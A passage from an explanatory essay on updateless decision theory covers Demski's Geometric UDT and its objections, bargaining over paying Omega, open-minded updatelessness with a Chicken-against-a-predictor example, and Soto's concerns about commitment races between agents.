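| Fallback | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Always rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 | 200 × (−90) = −18,000 |
| The deal | 150 | 112.5 | 131.25 | 50 × 22.5 = 1,125 |

Ordinary UDT would always make rainbows. Geometric UDT gives up some prior expected value so that the outcome under each hypothesis is no worse than the fallback. The resulting policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other policy is better under one hypothesis without being worse under the other. Any such policy also maximises expected utility under some weights, which here are about 31 per cent for rainbows and 69 per cent for puppies. Demski calls these weights the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior of one half each. The agent is still updateless, but its weights do not match its beliefs.

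However, the guarantee applies to what people value across both worlds, and doesn't ensure that they get what they value in their own. Under the deal, people in rainbow-world get a universe of puppies, and their only consolation is the rainbows that the AI would have made in puppy-world.

Commenters on the proposal raised other objections, and Demski had already pointed out a problem with opposed hypotheses. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, any gain on one is a loss on the other, so a policy that does worse on neither has a gain of zero on both. A single opposed pair therefore makes the product of the gains zero, and the rule is indifferent between the policy and the fallback even if the policy is better on every other hypothesis. If the set of hypotheses is so broad that each has its opposite, as Demski expects to be common in machine learning, no policy improves on the fallback for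 all of them. He suggested requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but did not say how to choose one.

The rule has another flaw, which is easier to fix. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so a policy that does worse than the fallback on both hypotheses can win. In the last example, making nothing loses 100 on one hypothesis and 90 on the other, for a product of 9,000, while the deal's product is only 1,125. To fix this, the rule has to exclude every policy that does worse than the fallback on any hypothesis.

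The deepest objection was that the original policy may not have been a mistake. If people would be just as happy to have their values satisfied in another world, then it doesn't matter which world the AI is in, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would be right if "half rainbows, half puppies" accurately described what people want, but he meant it to describe their uncertainty about what they really want. If they really want puppies, a universe of rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe, and he preferred a policy that people know is better by their true values, whatever those are.

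That policy is better than the updateful fallback on either hypothesis, but not better than always making rainbows. In the original example with nosy values, if rainbows are right, Geometric UDT gets 100 where ordinary UDT gets 200. Geometric UDT is a kind of insurance against being wrong about values, and someone who simply maximises expected utility has no reason to use it. According to Demski, the crux is whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility.

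One commenter proposed the simpler fix of giving the AI local preferences from the start, so that it tries to satisfy the people it observes and ignores other worlds. This restores the easy version of the example, but it misrepresents people whose values really are nosy.

### Does the bargaining agent still pay Omega?

Demski's 2024 essay already used bargaining, an idea he credited to Garrabrant and Diffractor, to defend the intuition that an agent should pay Omega a few times but not forever. Suppose that Omega will ask for payment five times over the same coin toss, that the agent starts with $500 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and that it maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails. If it never pays, the product is 500 × 500 = 250,000. The agent does best by paying twice, which gives 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000. Paying three times gives slightly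 less, and paying all five times gives zero because the agent has nothing left on tails.

This calculation takes $0 on each side as the fallback. In Geometric UDT, the fallback is what an updateful agent would do, which is refuse and keep $500 on each side. Paying once then gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, the agent never pays Omega, just like an updateful agent. If the toss is a chance event within a single hypothesis, the agent pays. So the answer to the problem that UDT was built to solve depends on how someone divides the prior into hypotheses. Demski suggests adjusting each hypothesis's influence by its probability so that such divisions matter less, but this doesn't help here because one side still loses. In 2024 he had noted that the tails side gets nothing for paying, and could only imagine it agreeing to pay as part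 of a larger bargain.

### Revising the prior for new ideas

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) addresses a different weakness in the prior. A limited agent may never have thought of a possibility that matters, so its prior gives that possibility no weight. When such a possibility occurs to it, a *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior. This differs from conditioning because the agent sets new weights for a larger set of worlds.

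One example is a game of Chicken against a predictor. The predictor moves first, and the agent sees that move before making its own. The agent gets 0 if it drives straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if it swerves and the predictor drives straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that the agent will drive straight whatever happens, so the agent adopts the policy of always driving straight and expects to get 0. The predictor drives straight anyway. It now occurs to the agent that some predictors may be "crazy" and never swerve.

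Let q be the probability that the agent thinks it should have given to crazy predictors at the start. By this revised prior, always driving straight is worth −10q, and swerving when the predictor drives straight is worth −1. The agent should therefore swerve if q is above 0.1. If q is 0.05, it drives straight and crashes, even though it can infer that this predictor is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. The open-minded agent is still updateless about everything it has thought of.

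Open-mindedness can also let others exploit the agent. When q is one half, the agent will swerve once it has thought of a crazy predictor. A normal predictor can foresee this, drive straight to make the agent think of one, and leave it with −1. A closed-minded agent would have got 0 against the same predictor. Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to change its policy where doing so would let others exploit it. By the revised prior, however, that version's policy is worth −5, because half the predictors it might meet will crash into it. They prefer the version that risks exploitation.

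Macé and colleagues don't say what value q should have. An agent could give equal weight to every type of predictor, or consider how evolution might have produced each type. A popular rule keeps the relative weights of the old possibilities the same when the agent thinks of a new one, but some philosophers object that thinking of it can be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues also don't claim that an agent would always want to remain open-minded. It might prefer a fixed policy if that took less computation, if it feared adopting beliefs it doesn't now endorse, or if other agents could predict a fixed policy more easily and so took it more seriously.

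A commenter on the proposal's side explained under Demski's essay that the original idea allowed two reasons for revising a prior: becoming aware of new possibilities and reflecting on how to set priors. Awareness alone doesn't help with the endless mugging or the lizards, because the agent had already thought of heads and its prior already included Lizard World. The agent would have to conclude on reflection that Lizard World never deserved so much weight. This is close to the view of Dai, who treats the choice of prior as an open philosophical question.

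### When two fixed priors meet

A bad prior can do more damage when other agents react to it, as when Soto's two drivers both commit early to going straight and crash. Soto doubted that greater intelligence would remove this danger. A sufficiently capable system can easily beat a human at Go but not a copy of itself, and Soto thought bargaining was more like playing the copy, because every improvement in one side's reasoning also gives the other side new ways to seek an advantage. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or easily reach agreements that left no mutual gains unclaimed.

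Soto also didn't expect competition to clearly favour updateless agents. Gamblers who bet everything on their estimates tend to go broke before cautious ones do, and an agent that stakes everything on its prior might fail in the same way. But an agent that always adapts to others may lose most of its resources to those who exploit it. Soto didn't know which effect would be stronger.

One commenter proposed a way to avoid the crash. Each driver first offers a fair joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver has already committed to going straight, the first goes straight too, just often enough to leave the other worse off than under the fair plan. Suppose both drivers have the payoffs from the game with the predictor. The fair plan is then worth −0.5 to each. A driver who always goes straight gets −10 times the probability of a crash, which is worse than −0.5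 if his opponent goes straight more than 5 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent, the opponent's expected payoff is −1.45, compared with −1 for always swerving.

Soto agreed that real agents might do much better with methods like this, but doubted that everyone would accept the same idea of fairness. A driver who thinks the faster car deserves priority might punish someone who insists on a coin toss, and each would see the other as the bully. Another commenter thought the trouble had little to do with updatelessness. In his view, people want a decision theory to solve multiplayer problems as if there were only one player, which no theory can do.

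Soto also argued that open-mindedness doesn't remove the conflict between learning and commitment, and only helps an agent choose which partial commitments look safest by its present beliefs. A defender of the proposal replied that an agent following the theory will stop being open-minded if it knows of specific ways others might punish open-mindedness and gives them enough weight. If it knows of none, the defender argued, it has no reason to expect harm.

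Soto thought it more practical to study particular priors and environments than to look for a rule that works for every prior. For example, if people saw a newly built AI about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it facts they already had good reason to think were safe to learn.
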